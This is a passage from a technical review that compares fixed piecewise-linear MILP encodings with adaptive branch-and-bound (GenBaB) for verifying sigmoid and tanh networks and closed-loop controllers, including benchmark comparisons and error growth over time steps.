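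This result probably understates how well fixed partitions can perform. The MILP used one binary variable per piece, or roughly 3,200 for the smallest network and 128,000 for the largest. A logarithmic encoding would need seven per neuron instead of 100. The MILP also took its big-M constants from interval analysis, which gives loose ranges in deep networks. The growth with depth is still a reasonable concern, because each extra layer adds segments to choose from and widens the starting ranges.

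The third experiment comes from chemical engineering. *Physics Informed Piecewise Linear Neural Networks for Process Optimization* (2023) replaces tanh with three or five linear pieces and compares solving the resulting MILP with optimising over the exact tanh. The exact problem took more computing time, particularly with a global solver. Five pieces came closer to the exact solution than three, for a small increase in time. Global solvers usually split variable ranges as they search, so the experiment loosely compares fixed and adaptive methods. However, the linear pieces are approximations, not bounds, so the MILP's answer proves nothing about the original network. The MILP also gains speed by accepting an error that the global solver is designed to remove.

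Nor is it possible to combine the separate results for the two approaches. The main tests on smooth activations differ in nearly every way that affects runtime:

| Test | Smooth activations | Task | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVERT on the tanh pendulum, by Sidrane and colleagues | 25 per time step | Reachable sets over 20 steps | Gurobi; no runtime published |
| MILP in *Verisig* | 32 to 1,280 | Range of a controller's output | Gurobi |
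| Fixed segments, by Wu and colleagues | 784 | Largest provable image change | 8 CPU threads, 20 minutes |
| GenBaB on CIFAR-10, by Shi and colleagues | 400 to 2,000 | Same label under small pixel changes | GPU, 5 minutes |

These figures would not be comparable even on identical hardware. A search that checks only the sign of h can stop once every bound is positive, but a reachable-set computation must continue until it has found each minimum and maximum to the required accuracy.

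A fair test would be easy to set up on Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sigmoid network, which has four layers of 100 neurons. A logarithmic encoding with ten breakpoints per neuron would need 1,600 binary variables. Both verifiers could start from the same pre-activation intervals, have the same five-minute limit, and be compared by the number of images each one verified. One would still run on a CPU and the other on a GPU, so the test should also report the cost of the computing time.

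### When to use each approach

For image classifiers and other networks with hundreds of smooth neurons, adaptive splitting is the better default. It adds detail only where the proof needs it, so the user doesn't have to guess the margin. A guess that is too high can make a fixed model too coarse to complete the proof. GenBaB has results on networks of this size, while fixed MILP models of sigmoid or tanh networks have had no comparable success.

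A fixed partition makes more sense when the network has a few dozen smooth neurons and simulations suggest a comfortable margin. It also suits a user who wants the size of the worst case and not just a yes or no. The MILP solver gives a proven bound on h and an input that nearly attains it in the model, and running the network on that input shows how much of the difference comes from the approximation. The MILP can include extra linear constraints on the inputs, or conditions joined by "or", without a new verification algorithm.

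Another possible advantage is that one model can be reused for many queries. Schwartz and colleagues note that their optimised partition can serve a set of test images, which spreads the setup time across them. That time can be significant for small networks. Reuse helps most when every neuron has its own learned curve. For sigmoid and tanh the saving is small, because tables of optimal breakpoints already exist and GenBaB's cut points are also reusable. The solver must still run a new search for each input region, and the shared partition must cover every interval a query might need.

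Long unrolled horizons are harder for both. The recursion for layers also applies to time steps. If the closed loop multiplies an error in the state by at most r per step, and the bounds add e at each step, the error after T steps is at most

e(1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−1)).

Over ten steps, the final error is about 4.5e for a loop with r = 0.8 and 26e for one with r = 1.2. Keeping it at the single-step level would therefore take about twice as many segments per activation in the first loop and five times as many in the second. The model also needs a new copy of every activation at each step.

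A MILP is still a good choice here when the controller is small, because it preserves the relationships between successive states that a sequence of boxes would lose. OVERT also keeps the number of segments down by rebuilding the bounds for each step's range. GenBaB can handle general computation graphs and could in principle verify an unrolled loop, but each extra step adds more neurons to split and another layer of loose linear bounds.

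For larger controllers, a full MILP over many steps may be impractical to solve. Akinwande and colleagues, who build MILP-based tools themselves, write that combinatorial methods often require too much computation and that many successful verifiers propagate sets and refine them instead. It is then more practical to verify a few steps at a time and divide the starting set wherever the enclosures grow too large.
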